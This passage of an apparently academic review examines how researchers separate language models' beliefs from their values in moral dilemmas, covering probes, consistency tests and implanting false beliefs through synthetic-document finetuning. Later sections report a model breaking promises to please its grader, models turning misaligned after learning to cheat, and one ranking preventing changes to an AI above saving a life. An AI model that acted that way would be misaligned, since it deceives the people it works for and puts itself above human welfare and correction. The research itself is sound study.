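Models may fill gaps in different ways, so a researcher may not be able to compare their values just by giving them the same bare dilemma. A survey of models' general beliefs gives some reason to think they do differ in this way. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models from six companies two questionnaires that psychologists had designed for people.

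One questionnaire measures whether respondents see the world as good, safe, enticing and alive, in the sense of having intentions. On average, the models scored lower than a sample of 5,171 people on all four scales. Claude Opus 5 was close to the human average on the first three, while GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest scores for goodness and safety. Rewording the questions barely changed the results.

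The other questionnaire covers 119 positions on subjects such as human nature, knowledge and authority. The models agreed completely on 53 of them. They disagreed most about a few subjects, including whether morality has a transcendent source and whether tradition is a source of knowledge. Two runs of the same model gave different answers to 13% of the questions on average, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. So the models differ, but answers vary enough by chance between runs that a single run would be a poor guide to any one model.

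Post-training may contribute to the gloomier answers. The base model of Llama 3.1 70B, which had only been pretrained, scored within or close to the human range, while Meta's assistant version scored significantly lower on goodness, safety and aliveness. This evidence comes from only one pair of models.

A model that thinks the world is dangerous might expect rescues to fail and operations to go wrong, and so be less willing to sacrifice anyone for an uncertain benefit. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did not test this. They asked far more general questions than whether an implant will work, and they acknowledge that a model's stated positions may not guide its behaviour elsewhere. Their survey makes it likely enough that models fill in unstated facts differently to justify checking, but the researcher still needs to ask each model about the patients.

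### The cost of added details

Every fact added to a scenario can prompt new inferences. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of placing the nuclear scenario in the Middle East. This settles the region, but democracy is more closely tied to religion there than in the world as a whole, so respondents' beliefs about the country's religion may differ even more between the democratic and non-democratic versions. Added details can also make a case unbelievable. Dafoe and colleagues note that no Western European democracy uses Sharia law in criminal trials, so a vignette that describes one will not make respondents imagine a real kind of country.

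Experiments with models suggest the same. In several models that Lin and colleagues tested, adding a person's region, income, education and marital status at first increased the unintended shifts. Adding details about religion and the survey's topic then reduced them. Gui and Toubia found that a stated fact can also have too much influence. When they included the price of a competing drink, their simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, whereas real shoppers often don't compare prices. As they added more facts about each shopper, the simulation matched real people better at first, then worse.

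The same could happen with the implant. A model may treat a battery that nobody can replace as an odd choice for a hospital, or treat the mention of ten years as a sign that the number of years is supposed to decide the answer.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to know what a model would recommend should give it realistic patient records, since the model's assumptions will affect real recommendations too. For a researcher who wants to know whether the model values youth, the bare version is no more neutral than the detailed one, because it lets the model assume whatever usually goes with being 70. The objection is a good reason to add only details relevant to the choice and to repeat the placebo questions after each addition. Fixing the same fact in several ways also helps. An unreplaceable battery and a drug that stops working after ten years should prompt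 different side inferences, so if both versions give the same result, those inferences probably didn't cause it.

Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. When their prompt explained that the price had been drawn at random, every model they tested got better at predicting real people's purchases, by between 1% and more than 60%. But the new prompt also asked the model to act as an expert predicting what customers would do, instead of as a customer, which may account for some of the improvement.

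Telling a model that the patients' ages in a dilemma are random reveals that the study is about age, and models can behave differently depending on what they think a test is measuring. The researcher could instead say that a computer drew each patient's age, occupation and home town at random. The model would still have a reason not to infer anything else from the ages, but would find it harder to guess which feature the researcher is studying.

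## Measuring a model's beliefs and testing whether they guide its choices

If a researcher asks how likely the shove is to save the five people, a language model will give a number, but that number may be unrelated to whatever makes the model refuse to push. The model may have learned to give plausible percentages from one part of its training and to decline questions about killing from another.

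Economists who want honest probabilities from people often pay for accuracy. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who reports a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. A person who thinks the chance is 70% expects to earn 79 cents on average by saying so, but only 75 cents by saying 90%. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that such payments don't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could.

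### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs in the model's activations instead. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that reads the activations for a sentence and estimates whether the model represents the sentence as true. They would call what a probe finds a belief only if it meets four criteria, each to a reasonable degree:

- Accuracy. On questions where the model ought to know the answer, most of what the probe reads out is true.
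- Coherence. The readings fit together logically and survive rewording. "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same reading when its two halves are swapped.
- Uniformity. The same way of reading the activations works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the weights of trolleys.
- Use. The model draws on the representation when it works out what to output.

A probe's accuracy alone can be misleading. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had scored above 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%, so the probes had detected something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" would be roughly as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".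 There is also some evidence against uniformity, since other researchers found that the direction representing truth could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

A researcher can test whether a model uses a representation by altering that representation and checking whether the output changes. In an example that Herrmann and Levinstein invented, someone is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, the model was using that representation.

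For a dilemma, the most important criterion is use, meaning whether the representation affects the model's choice. A representation that doesn't affect the choice can't explain why the model refused to push, even if it is accurate and coherent. Accuracy is harder to check because it requires settled facts, and nobody has tested what would happen in the footbridge case. A researcher would have to validate the probe on ordinary questions about mass and speed, then rely on uniformity across topics when applying it to the trolley.

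### Testing stated probabilities against choices

Yamin and colleagues tested whether models' beliefs guide their choices, without examining the models' internals. They gave models clinical evidence about a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same evidence and asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

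The experiments used 200 sampled patients, with five repetitions each, in four settings. Two settings used real records, one for structural heart disease and one for diabetes. The other two used probabilistic models of fever and of crying that an expert in paediatric medicine built. The language models were GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

Their sufficiency test checks whether the choice still helps to predict the patient's true condition once the stated probability is known. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 30% is everything the model made of the evidence, both groups should turn out to have the disease equally often. If 20 of the 40 have it but only 10 of the other 60 do, the model picked up something about the patients that it left out of the number. In symbols, a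 sufficient probability p satisfies

P(disease | p, choice) = P(disease | p).

All 16 combinations of model and setting failed. To measure how badly they failed, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's condition first from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the choice together. The table gives the percentage by which adding the choice reduced the squared error of the predictions.

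| Setting | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18 | 10 | 22 | 15 |
| Crying | 6 | 7 | −3 | 11 |
| Fever | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Most of the failures are small, except for Llama's and those of every model on heart disease. A model's stated probabilities may be nearly sufficient in one subject but leave out a good deal in another. Correcting the probabilities for being consistently too high or too low didn't fix the problem.

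A model that chose at random and stated random probabilities would pass the sufficiency test, since neither would carry any information about the patient. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a monotonicity test, which checks that choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. With two options, this only means that the model diagnoses the condition more often when it gives a higher probability. With three, deferral may become more common and then rarer again, so they give each action a a weight d(a) for how much better it is when the patient has the condition than when the patient doesn't. For any two probabilities p < p′, the average weight must not fall:

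Σ share of a at p × d(a) ≤ Σ share of a at p′ × d(a).

Suppose ruling out the condition has a weight of 0, deferring has a weight of 0.4 and diagnosing has a weight of 1. If a model's shares for these actions are 80%, 20% and 0% at low probabilities, the average weight is 0.08. At medium probabilities, shares of 30%, 60% and 10% give 0.34, and at high ones, shares of 0%, 20% and 80% give 0.88. This model passes because the average rises with the probability, even though deferral rises and then falls. The researcher doesn't need to know the weights in advance, because a model passes if at least one set of weights works.

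The choices clearly rose with the probability in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with no change between some levels of probability. In the remaining combination, Llama clearly failed on fever. Results were weakest for diabetes, where no model clearly passed.

Passing both tests means that a near-rational agent who really held the stated beliefs could have produced the same data. Yamin and colleagues describe this as closer to failing to disprove the model's report of its beliefs than to proving it. A sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could still pass.

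They also checked coherence, by asking models for the chance of disease overall and then for the chance given each possible value of some further fact. For the footbridge, the equivalent rule would be

P(rescue) = P(heavy) × P(rescue | heavy) + P(not heavy) × P(rescue | not heavy).

The models broke this rule much more than a conventional statistical predictor did, and the models that did well on the other tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. A model's stated probabilities can guide its choices reasonably well even when they are inconsistent with each other.

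The sufficiency test can't be applied directly to an invented dilemma because it needs a true outcome, but monotonicity can be tested without one. A researcher could write many versions of the footbridge case that vary how plausible the rescue is, ask for the probability and the choice in separate conversations, and check whether the model chooses to push more often when it gives a higher probability that the rescue will work.

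### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

Another approach treats every answer, including the stated probability, as a noisy sign of an unobserved belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single hidden number could account for a model's answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. It used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

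Three of the prompts asked about likelihood, as a number, as a range, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 also asked for decisions but specified when to say yes, in three ways that ought to be equivalent. For example:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Missing a patient who has the disease costs twice as much as screening one who doesn't.
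- A bet wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

If the probability of disease is p, the bet's expected gain is 2p and its expected loss is 1 − p, so it is worth taking when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3. The error penalties give the same inequality. In general, a ratio of r to 1 gives a threshold of 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19.

They call the hidden belief z, a number between 0 and 1, and assume that each yes-or-no answer depends on it as follows:

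log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z, with β > 0.

Each question has its own α and β, but all 16 answers about a case share one z. Smolin and Wilder assume that the numerical answer equals z on average, which fixes the scale of z. After fitting the formula to one set of cases, they estimated z for new cases from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. These predictions would fail if a language model had no consistent view of each case.

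For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. For the strongest models, they also remained accurate for a way of framing the decision, or a whole domain, that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

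The method can reveal a belief even when a model doesn't follow instructions precisely. Weaker models often demanded a higher probability before accepting a bet than before making the equivalent decision about screening. Their answers still rose and fell with z, so they seem to have had some degree of belief but acted on it differently depending on the wording. Their reluctance to bet could also be ordinary risk aversion. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

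In practice, one direct question asking for a numerical probability may be enough. In the best models, that probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers combined, but it gave much less in weak models.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's probabilities for the same case vary with the reasoning it writes first, which complicates asking about beliefs and choices in separate conversations. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each passage of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from differences between the passages. A model may therefore conclude in one conversation that the shove will work and in the next that it won't. To link a choice with the belief behind it, a researcher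 could let the model reason once about whether the man's body would stop the trolley, copy that reasoning into two new conversations, and ask for the probability in one and the choice in the other. In Smolin and Wilder's data, answers that shared a passage of reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that didn't.

Because the hidden-belief method needs no true outcomes, it could suit a dilemma. Alongside "Would you push him?", the researcher could ask for the chance that the shove saves the five, offer bets on it, and ask for decisions under stated thresholds. The fitted formula would then show how likely the rescue has to be before the model pushes half the time. In the notation of the break-even formula, with N people on the track, this threshold is

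p* = (w − d × t) / N.

If it were 40% with five people on the track, the weight on killing and the refusal norm would together equal the value of two lives.

But Smolin and Wilder tested no moral dilemmas, which raise a difficulty their tasks avoid. Someone who finds the shove horrible may both refuse it and underestimate its chance of working, as some of the research on people suggests. If a model did the same, a single hidden number could predict all its answers yet reflect both doubt that the shove would work and aversion to it. Missing answers could also be a problem. The analysis kept only cases in which all 16 answers were readable, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. Questions about pushing a man to his death might produce more missing answers, and a refusal norm could determine which ones are missing.

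### When the researcher supplies the values

If the researcher states how bad each mistake would be, there is only one right decision for any given belief. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* uses this to separate two errors: changing a belief because the stakes have changed, and choosing an action that doesn't follow from the belief. The researchers tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on 200 cases from 20 public datasets.

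In one case, a student has failed every course in the first year. The researchers first asked for the probability that the student would drop out, without mentioning any decision. In a new conversation they added that unnecessary support would cost 100 and that failing to prevent a dropout would cost 1,000, then asked for a probability and a decision together. Supporting the student is right if the probability is at least

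100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had given in the same reply. Mentioning the costs also shifted the probabilities they gave by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for chance variation, even though the evidence about the student was the same.

The researchers then trained the models on examples that combined each model's original probability with the decision that followed from it. Among models trained to answer directly, the shift in beliefs fell to 2 to 12 points. Three of the larger models, trained to reason through the calculation, made the wrong decision in fewer than 2% of cases when the payoffs took a familiar form. When the payoffs were unfamiliar, the models that answered directly still got 16% to 43% of their decisions wrong. A model can apparently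 learn to act on its beliefs in one format without learning the general rule.

These were small models, and the strongest models probably do better. But the shift in beliefs still matters for experiments that vary the number of lives at stake. Suppose a model gives the shove an 80% chance of saving five people but, because the stakes are higher, only a 40% chance of saving ten. It then expects to save four people in both cases. If it pushes equally often in both, it may look indifferent to the number of lives when it is actually weighing that number by the chance of success. Researchers should therefore ask for the probability again at each number of lives.

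The researchers also trained models to notice when a prompt left out one of the costs, and to withhold a decision when it did. Before training, models answering directly recognised in 11% to 43% of cases which cost, if any, was missing. Training raised this to at least 85%. A researcher who poses a moral dilemma leaves out the costs on purpose, so that the respondent will supply them. If the dilemma involves killing, a model with this training might reply that it can't decide without knowing how bad the killing is, which the researcher could easily mistake for a reluctance to endorse violence.

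### Changing a belief to see whether the choice follows

A close match between beliefs and choices doesn't show that the beliefs cause the choices. To show that they do, a researcher has to change the beliefs and keep everything else the same. Economists try to do this with information-provision experiments, which *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews.

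A researcher can't change the housing market, for example, but can tell a random half of homeowners something about it. If the information raised their expectation of price growth by 2 percentage points and lowered the share who sold their homes by 5 points, the estimated effect of the belief would be

change in behaviour / change in belief = −5 / 2 = −2.5.

The amounts in this example are invented, but the ratio comes from an experiment on home sales. The calculation assumes that the information affects behaviour only through the belief in question. Haaland and colleagues warn about cross-learning, in which people revise other beliefs as well. For instance, people given information about inflation also changed their minds about economic growth. This is the problem of information equivalence again. Researchers can reduce it by telling both groups the same thing about economic growth, though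 the extra information may distract from the main message.

Information can also affect people just by drawing attention to a subject. A common safeguard is an active control group, which receives different information about the same subject instead of none. It also helps to ask for people's beliefs beforehand. Some people will have guessed too high and others too low, so an accurate figure moves them in opposite directions and the average may not change at all. Prior beliefs also allow the researcher to calculate a learning rate, the weight β that people put on the new information:

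new belief = (1 − β) × old belief + β × information.

In one experiment on the risk of a recession, people initially accepted about a third of the correction (a learning rate of 0.32), but two weeks later the rate had fallen to 0.13.

Beliefs usually change more than behaviour does. One experiment raised people's estimate of the chance that a child born into the poorest fifth of families would stay there by almost 10 points, but had essentially no average effect on the policies they favoured. If the researchers hadn't measured the belief, they couldn't have told whether policy views were independent of beliefs about social mobility or whether people had ignored the information.

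For the footbridge case, a researcher could write two versions that both describe safety trials with weighted dummies. In one, a body of the man's weight stopped the trolley in 90 of 100 trials, and in the other, in 30. Suppose the model then gives the shove an 80% chance in the first version and 40% in the second. If those numbers are the beliefs that guide its choice, the break-even formula makes a prediction that doesn't depend on the model's values. With five people on the track, raising the chance from 40% to 80% should have the same effect as leaving it at 40% and putting ten people on the track, because

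5 × 0.8 = 10 × 0.4 = 4.

If the model pushes more often when there are more people but not when the rescue becomes more likely, the probability it states is probably not the belief that guides its choice. If neither change has an effect, the model may be following a norm of refusing whatever the consequences. The researcher would have to use numbers at which the model sometimes pushes, since neither effect may show if it almost never does. The formula also counts every life equally, so a modest difference wouldn't mean much.

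### Implanting a belief by training

Telling a model something in a prompt may not change what it believes. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the system prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B. When the model answered in line with one of these facts, it nearly always said where the fact came from. On their simplest questions, it treated the fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time.

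This doesn't necessarily matter for a hypothetical dilemma, where the model only has to accept what is true in the story. But a researcher may want to change the beliefs the model applies to the original footbridge case, which doesn't mention safety trials. Adding the trials to the prompt might also reveal the experiment's purpose to the model.

In synthetic document finetuning, researchers train a model further on many invented documents written as if some claim were true. For each claim, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, mixed 40,000 such documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

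The researchers then measured how deeply the model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, held the belief. They checked whether it used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They tried to argue it out of the belief and told it that its training had included something false. They also used probes to compare its representation of the claim with its representations of true statements.

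Plausible claims held up well on all these measures. Beliefs that the researchers put only in the prompt also influenced related tasks, but the model often gave them up when challenged. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were fragile even after training. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. The claim that a man's body can stop a runaway trolley may fall between the plausible claims and those that contradict basic knowledge, so a researcher would have to test how firmly the model held it.

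Training a separate model for every claim takes a lot of compute. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model on documents about thousands of different false facts, with each document preceded by the relevant fact in a marked section of the prompt. The model learned to treat new facts in that section as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts it hadn't seen in training, the rate of answers that treated the fact as true rose from 9% to 65% with 100 training facts and to 86% with 10,000. But these beliefs were easier to overturn than those from separate training. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning a fact's source raised the rate again, though the researchers caution that training a model to do well on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

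Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used implanted beliefs to test whether models trained by trial and error come to care about pleasing the grader, the automated system that scores their work. They trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

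A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The difference in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2, so the later version's choice depended much more on what it believed about the grader.

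The researchers had the same problems as the economists. In preliminary experiments, they described the preferences of only one authority, and models inferred that the others agreed. A model that then followed the grader's preference might have been trying to please its users. Giving the grader and the leadership opposite preferences removed this ambiguity. Both copies of the earlier version broke the promise much less often after the training, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. Comparing the copies cancels out much of this effect, as an active control group does. The documents avoided describing how AI models behave, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate that behavior.

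In a footbridge version, researchers would train one copy of the model on engineering reports in which a heavy person can stop a trolley, and another on reports in which nobody can. Neither set should mention anyone being pushed or discuss whether pushing would be wrong. If tests of belief depth confirmed that the copies disagreed about whether a person can stop a trolley, and the first copy pushed more often in the original case, doubt that pushing would work would be part of the reason for refusing. If both copies refused equally often, that doubt probably wouldn't be part of the reason. The experiment requires permission to train the model, which researchers outside the company that developed it usually have only if its weights can be downloaded.

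Training a belief into a model doesn't remove the problem of telling what it believes from what it says. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have to check an implanted belief in much the same way as any other, and that the model may only be playing a role. An implanted belief that passes some tests may still not have the intended effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that synthetic documents did not stop models from becoming more broadly misaligned after they learned to cheat on tasks.

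Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims, so their results don't show whether documents could also implant a moral view. This matters less for the footbridge case, where the researcher wants to change the model's belief about the trolley and leave its values alone. The larger limitation is that the trained copies no longer have the original model's beliefs. Comparing them can show how strongly the choice depends on the chance of rescue, but the researcher still has to ask the original model for its own estimate of that chance.

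## How values are estimated from choices

Most studies of what language models value record only which option a model picks. To infer a value from that choice, researchers have to make an assumption about what the model expects each option to lead to. This assumption differs between methods, and few studies check it.

### Moral rules and value labels

Scherrer and colleagues (2023) built MoralChoice, an early dataset of scenarios in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule, such as "Do not kill". In a typical case, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers worded each question in three ways, presented the two actions in both orders, and repeated every prompt. They averaged the replies to estimate how likely a model was to choose the rule-breaking action.

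Averaging reduces the influence of any one wording but does not remove the influence of the model's beliefs. If a model rarely chooses to kill the leader, this can be read as attachment to the rule only if we assume the model thinks the killing would free the hostages. A model that expects the gang to shoot the hostages in revenge would also refuse.

DailyDilemmas, a dataset by Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2025), contains everyday dilemmas and labels the possible actions with values. A model that often picks actions labelled "honesty" then counts as valuing honesty. Suppose the dilemma is whether to tell a friend that her business plan is bad, where telling her is labelled "honesty" and keeping quiet is labelled "kindness". A model that expects the plan to cost her all her savings may tell her out of kindness. The method assumes that the model connects each action with its labelled values, but whether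 it does often depends on what it expects to happen next.

### Utilities and exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to recover a model's whole ranking of possible outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking the Earth, and showed them in pairs to 23 models. They described the options as observations about the world, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" when it is indifferent is counted as choosing each option 50% of the time.

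They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, which has a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

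The largest models' choices fitted this formula well, and the chance that a model preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x fell below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

To compare lives, they used outcomes of the form "N people from country X are saved from terminal illness", and fitted a curve to the utilities for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

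An exchange rate is the ratio of two numbers of people with equal utility. If two countries have the same slope a, then

exchange rate = exp((b₁ − b₂) / a).

With a slope of 1, a gap of 2.3 between the two values of b gives an exchange rate of ten to one. Mazeika and colleagues reported rates for GPT-4o of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives to one atheist life. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, which applies a similar method, summarizes their result as GPT-4o valuing Nigerian lives at about 20 times American ones.

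The exchange rate depends exponentially on the utilities, so small errors in the utilities can become large errors in the rate. If the slope is 0.5, an error of 0.3 in one value of b changes the exchange rate by a factor of 1.8.

Rates have an advantage over raw utilities, whose scale is arbitrary. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* makes this point about games in which models can keep tokens for themselves or spend them on the environment. Multiplying every weight by the same factor leaves the rates unchanged, and choices can't reveal that factor. But a belief that applies to only one of the outcomes doesn't cancel out.

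### Reading the rates as beliefs

A sentence such as "100 people from Nigeria are saved from terminal illness" leaves most of the world unspecified. If the model fills in the rest, the utility of the sentence is an expected utility, averaged over the states of the world the sentence might describe.

Mazeika and colleagues found evidence that models do something like this. Larger models gave a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election a utility close to the average of their utilities for individual candidates winning, although the prompt gave no probabilities. Models also seemed to value some situations for their likely consequences. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with absurd ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The researchers present these results as signs of rational choice, which they may be, but the results also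 suggest that the fitted utilities contain the model's expectations.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives every life the same value. It assumes that 80% of the Americans described as saved would have found treatment anyway, but only 20% of the Nigerians. For every 100 people saved, it counts 20 extra American survivors and 80 extra Nigerian ones. If its utility depends on the logarithm of the number of extra survivors, the two curves are

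U(N) = a × ln(0.2 × N) for Americans, and U(N) = a × ln(0.8 × N) for Nigerians.

The exchange rate is then 0.8 / 0.2, or four American lives for one Nigerian life, even though the model values the two equally. A reader who treats this rate as a measure of the model's values assumes that the model expects being "saved" to make the same difference in every country.

The description can also be bad news. If you hear that an American has survived malaria, you may conclude that malaria is spreading in the United States. A preference for hearing about a Nigerian survivor could then reflect worry about an outbreak.

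A critic who reran the released code argued that models might be comparing pieces of news in this way instead of deciding whom to save. The original options did not specify that choosing one group meant the other would die. The critic added that information, so one option read, in effect, "600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die" and the other reversed their fates. After this change, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4.

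The original study's first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world implied by news, so a version with explicit deaths describes different states and needn't give the same utilities. To check whether differences in health care explained the results, the team had also tried adding "who would otherwise die" and found similar rates. But the first author acknowledged that models don't have a single utility function, and that the rates were much closer to one when models reasoned before answering.

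If the models accepted the added words "who would otherwise die", those words are evidence against the idea that the models expected the Americans to find treatment anyway. The critic's result shows that the rates depend heavily on wording, but it doesn't establish that beliefs were responsible. As with the two implant patients, the new wording might have triggered a refusal norm that pushed the rate towards one. Neither side asked the models how likely each group was to survive without help, which would have tested the role of beliefs directly.

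Saying that GPT-4o "is willing to trade off" ten lives for one suggests that the model would apply the same rate when advising a charity or a military planner. The experiment didn't include such tasks, so this is a further claim, whether or not the rates reflect beliefs.

### The same choice in another setting

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* whether the utilities stay the same when the model is given a task. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, pairs drawn from 50 outcomes. The models chose one outcome from each pair, either with no stated purpose or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

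The broad order of outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. However, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and human lives were among the least stable categories. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing changes to an AI ranked above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. When no purpose was stated, it didn't rank above preventing a death in any region.

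For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Trhlik and colleagues define a rate as the ratio of two utilities, not of two numbers of lives, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the ten-to-one result. A ratio of utilities becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, which may explain why some pairs varied more than a hundredfold. The median is less affected by these extreme pairs.

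These shifts could come from the model's beliefs about its audience. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects a Reddit user to say, without changing how it ranks the outcomes itself. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user wants. Dropping the writing task wouldn't solve this, because the model can also infer something about who is asking and why from a bare question.

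The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* uses similar comparisons with newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and ranks people, companies and countries according to the models' choices. For people, its four questions include whom the model cares about more and whom it trusts more to do the right thing. The answer to the question about trust depends on the model's beliefs as much as its values. Two models that agree on what is right may rank two politicians differently because they make different predictions about how the politicians will behave.

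Even consistent choices would not be enough to separate a model's values from its beliefs. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one utility function can account for a model's judgments about what a person would pay for flights, rentals and hotel rooms. Even if one function fits, it may misrepresent the person. Similarly, a model with steady but false beliefs about foreign hospitals would make consistent choices between patients.

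### Weights on attributes

A researcher can describe options by several attributes and estimate how much each one matters, instead of giving each outcome a single utility. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) uses this method for choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each drug had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, safety, adherence (whether patients keep taking it) and durability. Each drug in a pair was better than the other on at least one attribute, and the model had to choose the one that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years.

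They coded the ratings as −1, 0 and 1 and fitted a logistic model to each language model's choices:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ (weight of attribute × difference in rating between A and B).

β₀ captures any general leaning towards option A. The product for each attribute is its contribution, and the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is the "driver". The following example uses invented weights.

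| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | High | Medium | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Safety | Low | High | −2 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Durability | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Adherence | High | Medium | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If β₀ is zero, the total is −0.4, which gives drug A a 40% chance of being chosen. The predicted choice is B because of safety, even though efficacy has the largest weight.

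Freedman and Toni tested four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning. They fitted the weights on 400 problems per subject and predicted choices on 100 new ones, with several orderings and three replies for each prompt. The predictions matched 80.4% of the models' choices. Predicting choices by counting how many attributes favoured each option did 17% worse.

The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most, and their answer matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models to score how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring attribute matched the driver about as often (61.3%).

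In some of these mismatches, two attributes contribute almost equally, so naming the second-largest contributor is hardly a false report. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42% of cases in the quarter with the narrowest margins, compared with 11% in the quarter with the widest. This analysis defined the driver by the model's actual choice instead of the predicted one.

When the driver differed from the attribute the model had named, Freedman and Toni removed one of them from the description to see which had more influence. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59% of 314 cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36%. Some choices would have changed anyway, since repeated replies to the same problem often disagreed, but that variation alone wouldn't explain why removing the driver had the larger effect. In these cases the fitted weights were a better guide to the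 choice than the model's explanation.

The researchers also replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of replies, and it was the fitted driver in at most 1.6%. This shows that the models weren't picking attributes at random. It also suggests that the weights depend on beliefs, because the obvious reason to ignore a label's border is that it won't affect anyone's health.

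The weight on safety may depend on beliefs in the same way. Let v be the value the model gives to better patient outcomes, e the improvement it expects from one extra level of safety, and c any weight it gives to safety for its own sake. With t again standing for noise,

weight on safety = (v × e + c) / t.

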